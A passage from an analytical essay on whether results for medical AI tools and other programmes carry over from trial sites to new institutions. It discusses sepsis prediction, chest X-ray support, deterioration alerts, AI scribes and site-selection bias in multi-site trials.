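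To reduce unnecessary variation, the team looked for hospitals with about 850 beds and similar hours for their emergency teams. All four are also university hospitals. Their similarity makes the average effect easier to detect, but the differences among them will probably understate how much a small rural hospital would differ from them. The two hospitals that dropped out may have been the most useful for learning how results vary, since many hospitals are short of money.

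#### Nine Brazilian cities

*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial of LuAna, a chest X-ray system developed with Brazil's health ministry. Nine cities are due to switch from unaided to AI-assisted reading at randomly assigned monthly dates. The cities start in three batches, so the centres don't all have to be ready at once. Data collection began in January 2026, and the team expects to publish results by January 2027. The researchers hope that the share of X-rays that general doctors read correctly will rise from 67% to 77%.

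The protocol avoids several of the problems in the other trials. The team has promised not to change the model or its thresholds during the study, so supplier updates can't affect the results. Two chest radiologists read every image without seeing the doctor's answer or the AI output, and a third settles disagreements, so the team can measure the doctors' errors and the AI system's errors against the same standard in every city.

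After a city switches, doctors record their own reading of each X-ray before they see the AI output, then record a final one. Each X-ray therefore has one reading without help and one with it, from the same doctor on the same day, and comparing the two is very close to observing the effect directly. The first reading may still differ from ordinary unaided work, because a doctor who knows that help is coming might look less carefully. Doctors might also learn from the system and get better at reading X-rays alone. Comparing first readings after the switch with readings from cities still waiting could reveal either change.

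The AI system's failure rate may depend on where the images come from. It caught 88% of cases of partial lung collapse in the development data but 55% in an outside set of images, although it raised fewer false alarms there. For consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, its detection rate rose from 84% to 95%. Images in the trial will vary further because some doctors will photograph printed films on a light box, while others will capture the image from a screen. Da Silva and colleagues plan to test whether image quality affects the output, which could help explain differences between cities.

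The main analysis gives each city its own baseline but assumes that the AI system has the same effect in all of them. A model that lets the effect vary could be fitted to the same data, and nine cities would be enough to estimate roughly how much it varies. Without that analysis, a health official in a tenth city would have an estimate of the average effect but wouldn't know how far the effect in their own city might differ from it.

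### Average effects without local failure rates

In the completed trials, AI support improved the way staff worked more often than it improved patients' health. In Kenya, clinicians made better plans, but treatment failures did not fall significantly. In Houston, treatment began sooner, but disability didn't change detectably. GOLDEN BRIDGE II is the main exception, but it tested a package that went well beyond AI. In TRICORDER, staff mostly stopped using the device. None of these average effects can be assumed to hold at a new site. The trials also differ greatly in what they reveal about variation and errors.

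| Trial | What the lottery assigned | Institutions | Variation in effect between sites | Errors by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | Hospitals | 77 | Design cannot show it alone | Not a listed outcome |
| TRICORDER | GP practices | 205 | Design cannot show it alone | False alarms for heart failure, all practices together |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinicians | 16 clinics | Estimated, imprecisely | Unsafe advice after red alerts, all clinics together |
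| Wisconsin scribe | Practitioners' start dates | 1 | Only one institution | Average quality scores |
| UCLA scribes | Doctors | 1 | Only one institution | Doctors' impressions |
| Houston stroke alerts | Hospitals' start dates, except the last | 4 | One effect for all four | Design cannot show them |
| VITAL-MD | Hospitals' start dates | 4 | Will be very imprecise | Hidden scores would allow a count |
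| LuAna | Cities' start dates | 9 | Main model assumes none | Planned, against radiologists' readings |

In Kenya, experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. As in the council example, this average could hide one bad site. If each clinic contributed the same number of pieces, the rate could be 2.6% at 15 of them and 28% at the other.

Each clinic would have only about 62 pieces of advice, so a breakdown by clinic would give imprecise rates. It would still reveal a clinic with a rate of 28%, which would have about 17 unsafe pieces of advice while the others had one or two each. Researchers who have already paid for expert reviews could, at almost no extra cost, publish a table showing how many outputs were checked at each site and how many were wrong. Other institutions could then estimate how much failure rates vary.

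## One AI product observed at many institutions

Hospitals that already use an AI product can work out its failure rate from their own records, without a trial. Showing what the product changed is much harder, because ordinary rollouts rarely provide a fair comparison.

### A sepsis model at four health systems

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 2 came out in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running at 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the records of 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Sepsis occurred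 in 7,401 of those visits.

The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
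|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
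| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, which doesn't require a threshold, but an alert does. Wong and colleagues therefore found the threshold at each site that would flag 60% of patients with sepsis before they met the clinical definition, which fixes the sensitivity at 0.60. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model never flags, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. To find one case of sepsis, staff would have to examine nearly eight flagged patients at Michigan and four at OHSU.

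Chance explains almost none of these differences, because the 95% intervals for the AUROC and the predictive value extend only about 0.01 on either side of each estimate.

The 60% is also somewhat high. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory would catch a smaller share of cases with the same product, however well the model ranks the remaining patients.

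The new version of the model did outperform the old one at all four sites. The old version, which kept running in the background with its scores hidden, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital choosing between the two versions could rely on this result with some confidence, but it couldn't tell from the study how many false alarms to expect.

### Carrying Michigan's results elsewhere

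A hospital that had seen only Michigan's results might predict its own positive predictive value by the common shortcut mentioned earlier, which keeps Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and changes only the incidence, p:

predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At OHSU, where p is 6.4%, the model should correctly flag 0.60 × 0.064 = 3.8% of all patients and wrongly flag 0.17 × 0.936 = 15.9%. The predicted value is 3.8 / 19.7, or about 0.19. At MetroHealth, where p is 1.8%, the same calculation gives 1.1 / 17.8, or about 0.06.

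The last column of the next table applies the test suggested earlier for the councils, predicting each site's result from the average specificity of the other three.

| Site | Observed predictive value | Predicted from Michigan | Predicted from the other three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.13 | | 0.26 |
| OHSU | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Emory | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| MetroHealth | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

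Adjusting for incidence explains about half of the gap between Michigan and OHSU. For MetroHealth, the adjustment predicts that alerts would be right half as often as at Michigan, but they were right about 50% more often. It also predicts a difference in the wrong direction for Emory. Michigan's unadjusted 0.13 would have been a more accurate prediction for both MetroHealth and Emory.

Using three sites instead of one improves predictions at every target, but they can still be far off. Based on data from three sites, Michigan would have expected about three false alarms for each real case, but it received almost seven.

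Four sites are too few to give a useful range for a fifth. The usual prediction formula, applied to the four AUROCs on the log-odds scale, gives 0.48 to 0.98 for a new health system, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. More studies narrow the range only somewhat. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval for a new setting was wider, from 0.660 to 0.983. Most of the studies were retrospective, and several reused the same public datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than 34 studies with separate data would.

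### Why incidence was not enough

The formula assumes that sepsis is equally easy to spot at every hospital and that patients without sepsis are equally unlikely to set off an alert, but both assumptions seem false here. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, among people who arrived already ill with an infection. Wong and colleagues think the model recognises these cases better than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, often in someone with several other serious illnesses. The academic hospitals had more of the difficult cases and more sepsis overall, so higher incidence partly indicated a harder mix of patients. MetroHealth's lower incidence reduces the predictive value relative to Michigan's, but its easier mix of patients raises it by more.

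Length of stay probably matters too. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the study counts a patient as flagged if any score before sepsis reaches the threshold, so a longer stay creates more chances for a false alarm. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, specificity was 0.96 at both sites. About 4% of the scores that should have been low were high at each hospital, but this added up to false alarms for 17% of sepsis-free patients at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth.

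Length of stay can't be the whole explanation, because the model also ranked individual scores less accurately at Michigan (an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.86). When evaluators count scores instead of patients, specificity becomes similar across sites, but sensitivity, which was set to be equal at the patient level, ranges from 0.25 to 0.44. So whether a measure appears to carry over between sites can depend on whether evaluators count scores or patients.

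#### Four versions of one product

Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so the study compares four configurations. An alert threshold of 14 at Michigan identified the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

Tuning may also explain some of the difference in accuracy, for example if one site had more past data to tune on. Because each version ran at only one health system, the effects of tuning can't be separated from the effects of differences between patients. The study also doesn't show how the untuned model performs, since every site tuned it. The hospitals could learn more by running each site's version silently on the other sites' patients. That would give 16 results instead of four, and the hospitals could exchange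 models without exchanging patient records.

#### What counted as sepsis

The definition of sepsis is another possible source of variation. It requires worsening organ function, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. All four sites applied it in the same way, but doctors who order cultures readily will record more cases than those who order them sparingly. An alert can also increase its own chance of being counted as correct by prompting a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition requires.

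Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, but the old version was already sending alerts and may have affected the baseline rates. They recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

A fairer test of whether the findings apply at another hospital would group patients by where their sepsis began and how long they stayed, then reweight the groups to match that hospital. Wong and colleagues didn't report separate results for the emergency department and the wards. Length of stay would also need careful handling, because a successful alert might shorten it.

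### Unfamiliar patients or a faulty model

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the patients there differ from those in its training data, or because its predictions are less accurate even for similar patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish these causes in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve implant, using records of 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They left out each hospital in turn, built a model with data from the other four, and tested it both on the hospital left out and on patients from the other four whose records had not been used to build it.

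Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it, to measure how unfamiliar each new patient was. A network trained on the four hospitals' patients reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so a larger reconstruction error means a less familiar patient. The researchers then gave more weight to patients at the left-out hospital who resembled those at the other four, and checked whether the performance gap disappeared.

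The ordinary comparison showed a gap at four of the five hospitals. Weighting shrank or eliminated it at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so unfamiliar patients seem to have caused most of the gap there. The gap remained at hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% elsewhere. Weighting raised hospital 5's figure only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded features may have had different risks at hospital 5 than elsewhere, which would break the assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes.

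That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hospital 5 had 1,672 patients and about 45 deaths, so the difference in death rates is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. The performance measure, the Brier score (lower is better), also depends on how many patients die. Predicting the average risk for everyone would score about 0.026 at hospital 5 and 0.033 at the others. The weighting may also have worked poorly because hospital 5 treated its patients differently. Surgeons there reached the heart through an artery in the groin in 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

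The method is useful even without a firm diagnosis. In every test, the model made clearly larger errors for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones at the same hospital. At hospital 4, the error rose sharply for the least familiar tenth of patients. A hospital with few unfamiliar patients could therefore withhold the model's predictions for them and use it for everyone else. If unfamiliar patients make up a large share, as they did at hospitals 1, 4 and 5, the model needs adapting first.

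An institution can also share an autoencoder without sharing the records it was trained on. The four sites in the sepsis model example shared no patient data, but with an autoencoder trained on Michigan's records, OHSU or MetroHealth could check how many of its own patients resemble Michigan's.

### Adjusting for local antibiotic resistance

Adjusting for an outcome's prevalence has worked better for models that predict antibiotic resistance. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four US academic centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection before the laboratory result was available. Models built only on Stanford's patients performed unevenly at the other centres. Among the models for hospital patients' urine samples, the worst case was vancomycin, for which the AUROC fell from 0.838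 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina University's hospitals.

Models built on all four centres' data performed about equally well at each, with a median AUROC between 0.69 and 0.72. Every centre had contributed training data, so these results don't show how well the models would perform at a fifth hospital. At the same hospitals, splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, so the passage of time alone noticeably reduced performance.

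To test transfer to a new hospital, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on three centres and applied them to the fourth. They then corrected the predictions for the fourth centre's level of resistance:

local odds = predicted odds × (odds of resistance at the new hospital / odds in the training data)

If 20% of infections in the training data were resistant and 40% are resistant at the new hospital, the correction multiplies the odds by 2.67. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 23%. The correction doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

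The correction brought predictions closer to the observed rates in 15 of 20 comparisons. The average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In the five comparisons where resistance differed from its level in the training data by at least three points, the average gap fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points.

This correction depends on almost the same assumption as the calculation for Michigan. Patients with resistant infections have to look alike at every hospital, and so do patients without them. The assumption is more believable here because all four hospitals are academic centres, with overall resistance between about 18% and 23%. The sites in the sepsis study were different kinds of hospital, and incidence was 3.5 times as high at one as at another. The antibiotic test was also slightly unrealistic, because it used the new hospital's actual resistance rate,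 while a hospital applying the correction in practice would have to rely on last year's.

### Deterioration alerts at 11 New Jersey hospitals

None of these studies measures whether the model improved patients' outcomes. The largest recent attempt to measure this for one product at many hospitals involves another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to estimate the risk that a patient is about to get much worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, set it to alert a rapid response team directly when a patient's score entered the highest band, which starts at about 60 out of 100.

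Researchers from the group and from Rutgers, its partner university, published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. They compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the alerts began. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

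After adjusting for patients' recorded risks, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%. The raw figures imply a 24% fall, so recorded differences between patients accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Unrecorded differences could account for more.

Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the reduction. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more accurately calls the link an association.

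#### What else changed

The group was trying to reduce deaths in several ways at once. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes a separate sepsis alert with standard treatment orders, reviews of deaths at each hospital, and changes to staffing and ventilator care in intensive care units. Pennic notes that a sepsis alert suppresses the deterioration alert for six hours, so the two alert programmes shared patients.

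The dates suggest that the other programmes, or some wider trend, caused much of the fall in mortality. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the group piloted the index at its main hospital in May 2023, added three hospitals later that year, and extended it to the rest in March 2024. By June 2024 the group was reporting a 20% fall in mortality over two years. No hospital had the alerts for most of the first year, and most hospitals had them for only the last three months. The 20% figure covers all patients, not just high-risk ones, but it suggests that mortality was falling before the alerts could have had much effect.

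Some of that fall may also have been a recovery, since the group began its campaign after the pandemic, when its leaders concluded from an analysis that mortality could be lower.

A subtler problem is that the model's scores determine which patients count as high-risk. If staff who know about the alerts measure vital signs more often, the extra measurements may temporarily push some less seriously ill patients over the threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the threshold before the rollout and 231 of them died. If the same numbers reached it and died after the rollout, but another 242 patients who were never in danger also reached it, the death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% without any lives being saved. Adjusting for risk should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The group was also still installing Epic's records system at some hospitals until late 2024, which could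 change what staff recorded, and therefore affect both the scores and the risk adjustment.

The phased rollout could have addressed much of this. In late 2023, four hospitals had the alerts and the others did not, but all were part of the same campaign against avoidable deaths. Comparing changes in the two groups would remove any trend they shared. The comparison would be imperfect, because the main hospital went first and the pilot sites helped to adjust the system. Choosing the rollout order at random would have allowed a better comparison.

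In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a senior author says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That is probably right, and it means that another hospital can't get the same result just by buying the software.

#### The same index, used differently

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study at a single academic hospital, shows how much the procedure around the index can matter. It covers four general medical units where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so the alert is the main difference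 between them.

Emergency escalations, such as calls to the rapid response team or transfers to intensive care, were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). In New Jersey, where the alert went to the rapid response team itself, the team's visits rose by 12 points. Both results could be good for patients, but a hospital planning how many rapid response staff to employ would draw opposite conclusions from the two studies of the same index. The discontinuity design is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies only to patients near the threshold and provides little evidence about the sickest.

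*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) supports the New Jersey result. It evaluated another automated model linked to rapid response teams and found that deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower (10% to 22%) in the intervention group than in the comparison group. The New Jersey odds ratio corresponds to a reduction of about 14%. The agreement is encouraging, but neither study randomised patients or hospitals, and the two randomised US trials of similar systems mentioned earlier had conflicting results.

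### An AI scribe at nine NHS sites

Great Ormond Street Hospital led a study, sponsored by NHS England, of the AI scribe TORTUS at nine sites in London. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows 'transformative' patient benefits* reports that the study covered more than 17,000 patient encounters between June 2024 and February 2025, in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. With the scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. In the emergency department at St George's Hospital, staff saw 13.4% more patients per shift and took half as long to complete the first note.

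Digital Health calls the study a trial but mentions no random assignment, and without it the results could have other explanations. Clinicians who agree to try a scribe may be the ones whose notes take longest. People often work faster when they know someone is timing them. The number of patients an emergency department sees in a shift also depends on how many arrive, how ill they are and who is on duty. About 8% of patients did not consent to the scribe. If their consultations were longer or more delicate than average, leaving them out would make the scribe look faster than it is.

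The saving at St George's is much larger than the 9.5% per note that the better-performing scribe achieved in the randomised trial at UCLA. Part of the gap arises because the UCLA figure is an average over all visits, and doctors used that scribe in only about 30% of them. If the whole saving came from those visits, it averaged about a third in each. The remaining difference could come from the product, the kind of note, or the lack of a randomised control group at St George's.

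The main results cover time, workload and consent, but they also leave out how many of the 17,000 notes still contained an error after the clinician had checked them. The nine services were so different that they would have been well suited to testing whether a scribe makes more mistakes in an ambulance than in a GP's surgery.

Digital Health also reports an estimate that using the scribe in emergency departments across England could be worth £834 million a year. Most of this, £658 million, is the value of extra capacity, assuming each clinician could see about one more patient per shift. The estimate applies that gain to 11,055 emergency clinicians, although the emergency results come from one site, St George's. It does not adjust for how busy the other departments are, how their staff write notes now, or whether they would use the scribe.

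## How well multi-site trials have predicted results at other sites

The £834 million estimate for the NHS assumes that one hospital's gain would be repeated across England. Researchers have tested similar predictions against the results of randomised trials in schools, welfare offices and electricity companies. None of these trials tested an AI system, so they provide evidence about prediction across sites in general.

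### Six trials of school programmes

Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2023), in *Using a Multi-Site RCT to Predict Impacts for a Single Site*, used six trials. The programmes were charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), two fast routes into teaching, summer reading, student mentoring and the prevention of gang violence. The researchers left out each site in turn and predicted its effect from the remaining sites in three ways:

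- **Plain average.** The prediction is the average effect at the other sites.
- **Lasso.** This is a regression that discards predictors that add little.
- **Regression trees.** This method, known as BART, adds up many small decision trees, so it can pick up combinations of features that a simple regression would miss.

Lasso and BART could use data on the students, the schools, how each site ran the programme, and what students without the programme received instead. This made prediction rather easier than it would be in practice, because a school can't be sure how it will run a programme it hasn't adopted.

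All three methods were accurate for mentoring and gang prevention, where effects hardly varied between sites, but none was accurate for charter schools or either teaching programme, where effects varied substantially. BART usually had the smallest errors when it used all four kinds of data, but they were still larger than 0.04 standard deviations of students' scores. That is the average effect of educational programmes on broad tests, according to a review that Olsen and colleagues cite. A head teacher relying on these predictions could therefore easily mistake an ineffective programme for a typical one, or the reverse.

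In these trials, the amount of variation between sites was a better indicator of whether a prediction would hold than the sophistication of the model used to make it.

### How often a local decision would be wrong

*Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions* (Orr, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) examined how often such errors would lead a local official to the wrong choice. It used trials of charter schools, classroom software and Head Start, a US programme for young children from poor families. In the table, effects and errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, and every prediction is the plain average of the effects at the other sites.

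| | Charter schools | Classroom software | Head Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions in the trial | 36 schools | 132 schools | 84 local organisations |
| Typical prediction error, by outcome | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Wrong decisions if any benefit justifies adoption | 45% | 49% | 45% |
| Wrong decisions if adoption requires an effect of 0.25 | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions if adoption requires an effect of 0.50 | 4% | 7% | 13% |

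The average effects in these trials ranged from −0.15 to 0.22, so the prediction errors were often larger than the effects. Adjusting for site characteristics, such as the share of poor students, rarely helped. In all nine cases where the plain average and an adjusted prediction differed significantly, the average did better. The largest apparent improvement was for seventh-grade maths at charter schools, where a model with five characteristics cut the typical error from 0.35 to 0.16. This difference was not significant.

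Orr and colleagues assume that an official adopts a programme if its predicted effect exceeds some cutoff, C. The chance of a wrong decision is then:

P(prediction < C) × P(true effect > C) + P(prediction > C) × P(true effect < C)

With a cutoff of zero, officials would do little better than by tossing a coin. With a cutoff of 0.50, they would usually be right, mainly because few programmes are that effective and the evidence would lead them not to adopt.

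The percentages may be too high because nobody knows a site's true effect. Orr and colleagues represent it by a spread of values around the site's own noisy estimate, so their formula can count mistakes that wouldn't occur. Suppose the true effect were 0.1 at every site and the average predicted it perfectly. If each site's estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the formula would still give a 36% chance of a wrong decision at a cutoff of zero. However, Orr and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because effects may change over time and sites outside a trial may differ more from the tested sites than the tested sites differ from one another. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

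The choice of cutoff matters for the councils too. Suppose the note-drafting tool cuts the error rate by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between councils. A council that wants any reduction should buy the tool, with about an 11% chance that its error rate won't fall. A council that needs a full one-point reduction to justify the cost has an even chance of being wrong, whether or not it buys. Some of those mistakes would do little harm, though, because many councils' reductions would be close to the cutoff.

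### Partial pooling and the Riverside result

Average results across sites hide unusual ones, and officials often want to copy the most successful site. In California's welfare-to-work programme, Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), that site was Riverside County. In *Was There a Riverside Miracle?*, Dehejia (2000) reanalysed the data with a statistical model and concluded that most of the variation between sites came from differences in who took part. In the 2003 journal version, Dehejia states more cautiously that the model captures much of the variation between sites.

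The model uses partial pooling, a compromise between analysing each county alone and treating all counties as identical. In its simplest form, the estimate for a tested site is:

w × the site's own result + (1 − w) × the result predicted from its characteristics

The weight on a site's own result, w, equals τ² / (τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of true effects among sites with the same characteristics and SE is the standard error of the site's result. Suppose one council's error rate falls by three points, with a standard error of one, while similar councils average a one-point fall and τ is 0.5. The weight is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so the best estimate for that council is a fall of 1.4 points, and the other 1.6 points were probably due to chance.

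A new county has no result of its own, so w is zero and the prediction depends entirely on the county's characteristics. Riverside's effect was statistically significant when Dehejia left out the uncertainty in predicting site effects, but not when he included it.

The model could have predicted San Diego's results from the county's characteristics, but it consistently underestimated Riverside's. Dehejia concludes that the model works reasonably well for sites that resemble those already observed. It is therefore more useful for predicting results in a typical county than for identifying a county that will outperform predictions as Riverside did.

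Explaining why Riverside did well is harder still. Allcott (2012) notes in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* that some analyses credit its emphasis on getting people into work. That explanation is valid only if no other unrecorded difference between the counties affected the results. The same caution applies to a council copying the training course of the best performer among 24.

In *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005) used data from three locations to predict the effects of job training at a fourth. Once they had separated people with recent work experience from people without it, adjusting for more characteristics barely changed the results.

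### Which sites go first

Leaving out one site at a time can't reveal a difference between the sites that took part and those that didn't. Suppose the drafting tool cuts errors by 1.5 points at the keenest third of councils and by 0.5 points at the rest, an average of about 0.8 points across all councils. If all 24 volunteers come from the keenest third, the trial's estimate will be about 1.5 points, and the predictions for each omitted volunteer will look accurate. Recruiting more volunteers from that third would make evaluators more confident in the estimate without bringing it closer to the average for all councils.

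Allcott found this kind of bias, called site-selection bias, in randomised trials of a programme run by the company Opower. Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households a letter that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013 there had been 111 trials, covering 8.6 million households.

At the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% in the first year. Allcott used data on 508,000 households at those sites to predict the effect at the 101 later ones, adjusting for features such as electric heating and swimming pools. The predictions were too high by 0.64 percentage points with one method and 0.40 with another. At national scale, an error of half a point would overstate the first year's savings by $690 million. The predicted and actual effects at the later sites were also uncorrelated, so the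 adjustments didn't show which sites would do better.

An evaluator could not have told from the early results that effects at later sites would often be smaller. After a small adjustment for how often households received letters, each of the first 11 sites had an effect of at least 1.34%, but 67 of the next 100 had effects below that.

Several kinds of selection caused the decline. Suppliers often started with households that used a lot of electricity and so could save more. When a supplier expanded to another group of customers, the effect was 0.09 points smaller on average. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to join, and their customers responded more. For-profit suppliers tended to join later and had smaller effects. The site characteristics that Allcott recorded explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

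Some of the decline might instead have happened because households everywhere became less responsive over time. Allcott considers this unlikely, partly because the decline within each supplier remained after adjusting for the start date. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, but assigning start dates by lottery would have made that easier.

Early sites may not benefit the most. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already run other good programmes, leaving less for a new one to improve. A council that volunteers to test an AI tool might have staff who already make few errors. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a trial among volunteers overstates the benefit at other sites.

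Selective trials can also make a treatment look safer than it is elsewhere. Allcott describes two large trials of surgery to clear a neck artery that admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials reported good results, but patients died at significantly higher rates at hospitals outside the trials. An AI system tested only at well-staffed hospitals could likewise be less safe at others if its safety depends on people catching its mistakes.

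Despite these problems, Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a programme's effect at a site better than a non-randomised study at the site itself. A council's own before-and-after figures therefore aren't necessarily more reliable than a trial run elsewhere.

#### Trial sites in China

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines 633 policy experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. The government typically tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Its planning commission says that these places should be fairly representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out, compared with roughly 50% expected under random selection. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this skew to political incentives, such as local officials' hopes of promotion.

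Local governments also spent almost 5% more in the policy areas under test during trials, especially where leaders had strong career incentives. They did not repeat this increase when a policy went national, so the trials measured the policy with more money and effort than it received in the rest of the country.

The central government did not fully correct for either problem. For example, a windfall from land sales during a trial made national adoption more likely, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After national adoption, places that resembled the trial sites benefited most. The journal version, *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), retains the findings on selection, effort and incomplete correction.

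Wang and Yang cite research that found little of this bias among US states that pioneered policies and in a group of experiments on microcredit and cash transfers. How much the bias matters probably depends on who chooses the sites and what they gain from a good result.

### Choosing sites more carefully

The most reliable remedy is to draw the sites at random from all those that might eventually use the programme. The average effect in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect across all of them. Allcott recommends grouping sites by characteristics that may matter and drawing at random within each group, which prevents a small sample from missing, say, every rural site.

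Organisations can refuse to take part, however. In a US job-training programme with 600 sites, evaluators had hoped to select sites at random within 20 groups. They approached about 200 sites, and only 16 agreed. A funder with enough authority could make participation a condition of receiving an AI tool. Otherwise, evaluators should at least compare the case mix and existing error rates of councils that agree with those of councils that decline.

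Even sampling sites at random doesn't make results at individual sites predictable. The Head Start trial chose its local organisations at random from those with more applicants than places, yet its prediction errors were as large as 0.21.

#### Covering the range of sites

When a study can include only a few sites, evaluators may do better to choose them deliberately. With k-median selection, they choose sites so that the others are as similar as possible to a chosen one in their recorded features. With synthetic purposive sampling, they choose sites so that a weighted average of them resembles each site left out. Both methods depend on evaluators having recorded the features that affect the result.

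These methods aim to represent the sites on a known list. But evaluators may expect the sites that eventually adopt a tool to differ from that list in a particular direction, such as being poorer. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, sets out a method for this situation, first posted in 2025. It starts from an upper limit on the expected squared error:

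L² × (D + U)² + σ²

D is the distance between the chosen sites and the eventual users in recorded features, and U is the corresponding distance in unrecorded features. L is the fastest the effect can change as features change, and σ² is the sampling variance. Choosing sites well can reduce D, but evaluators can't measure U.

The distance D is the average amount by which the chosen sites' features would have to change to match those of the eventual users. Suppose five candidate councils use interpreters in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of interviews, and a study can include only two of them. The table shows D in percentage points.

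| Councils chosen | If eventual users resemble the candidates | If every share is 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 6 | 20 |
| 20% and 40% | 10 | 10 |

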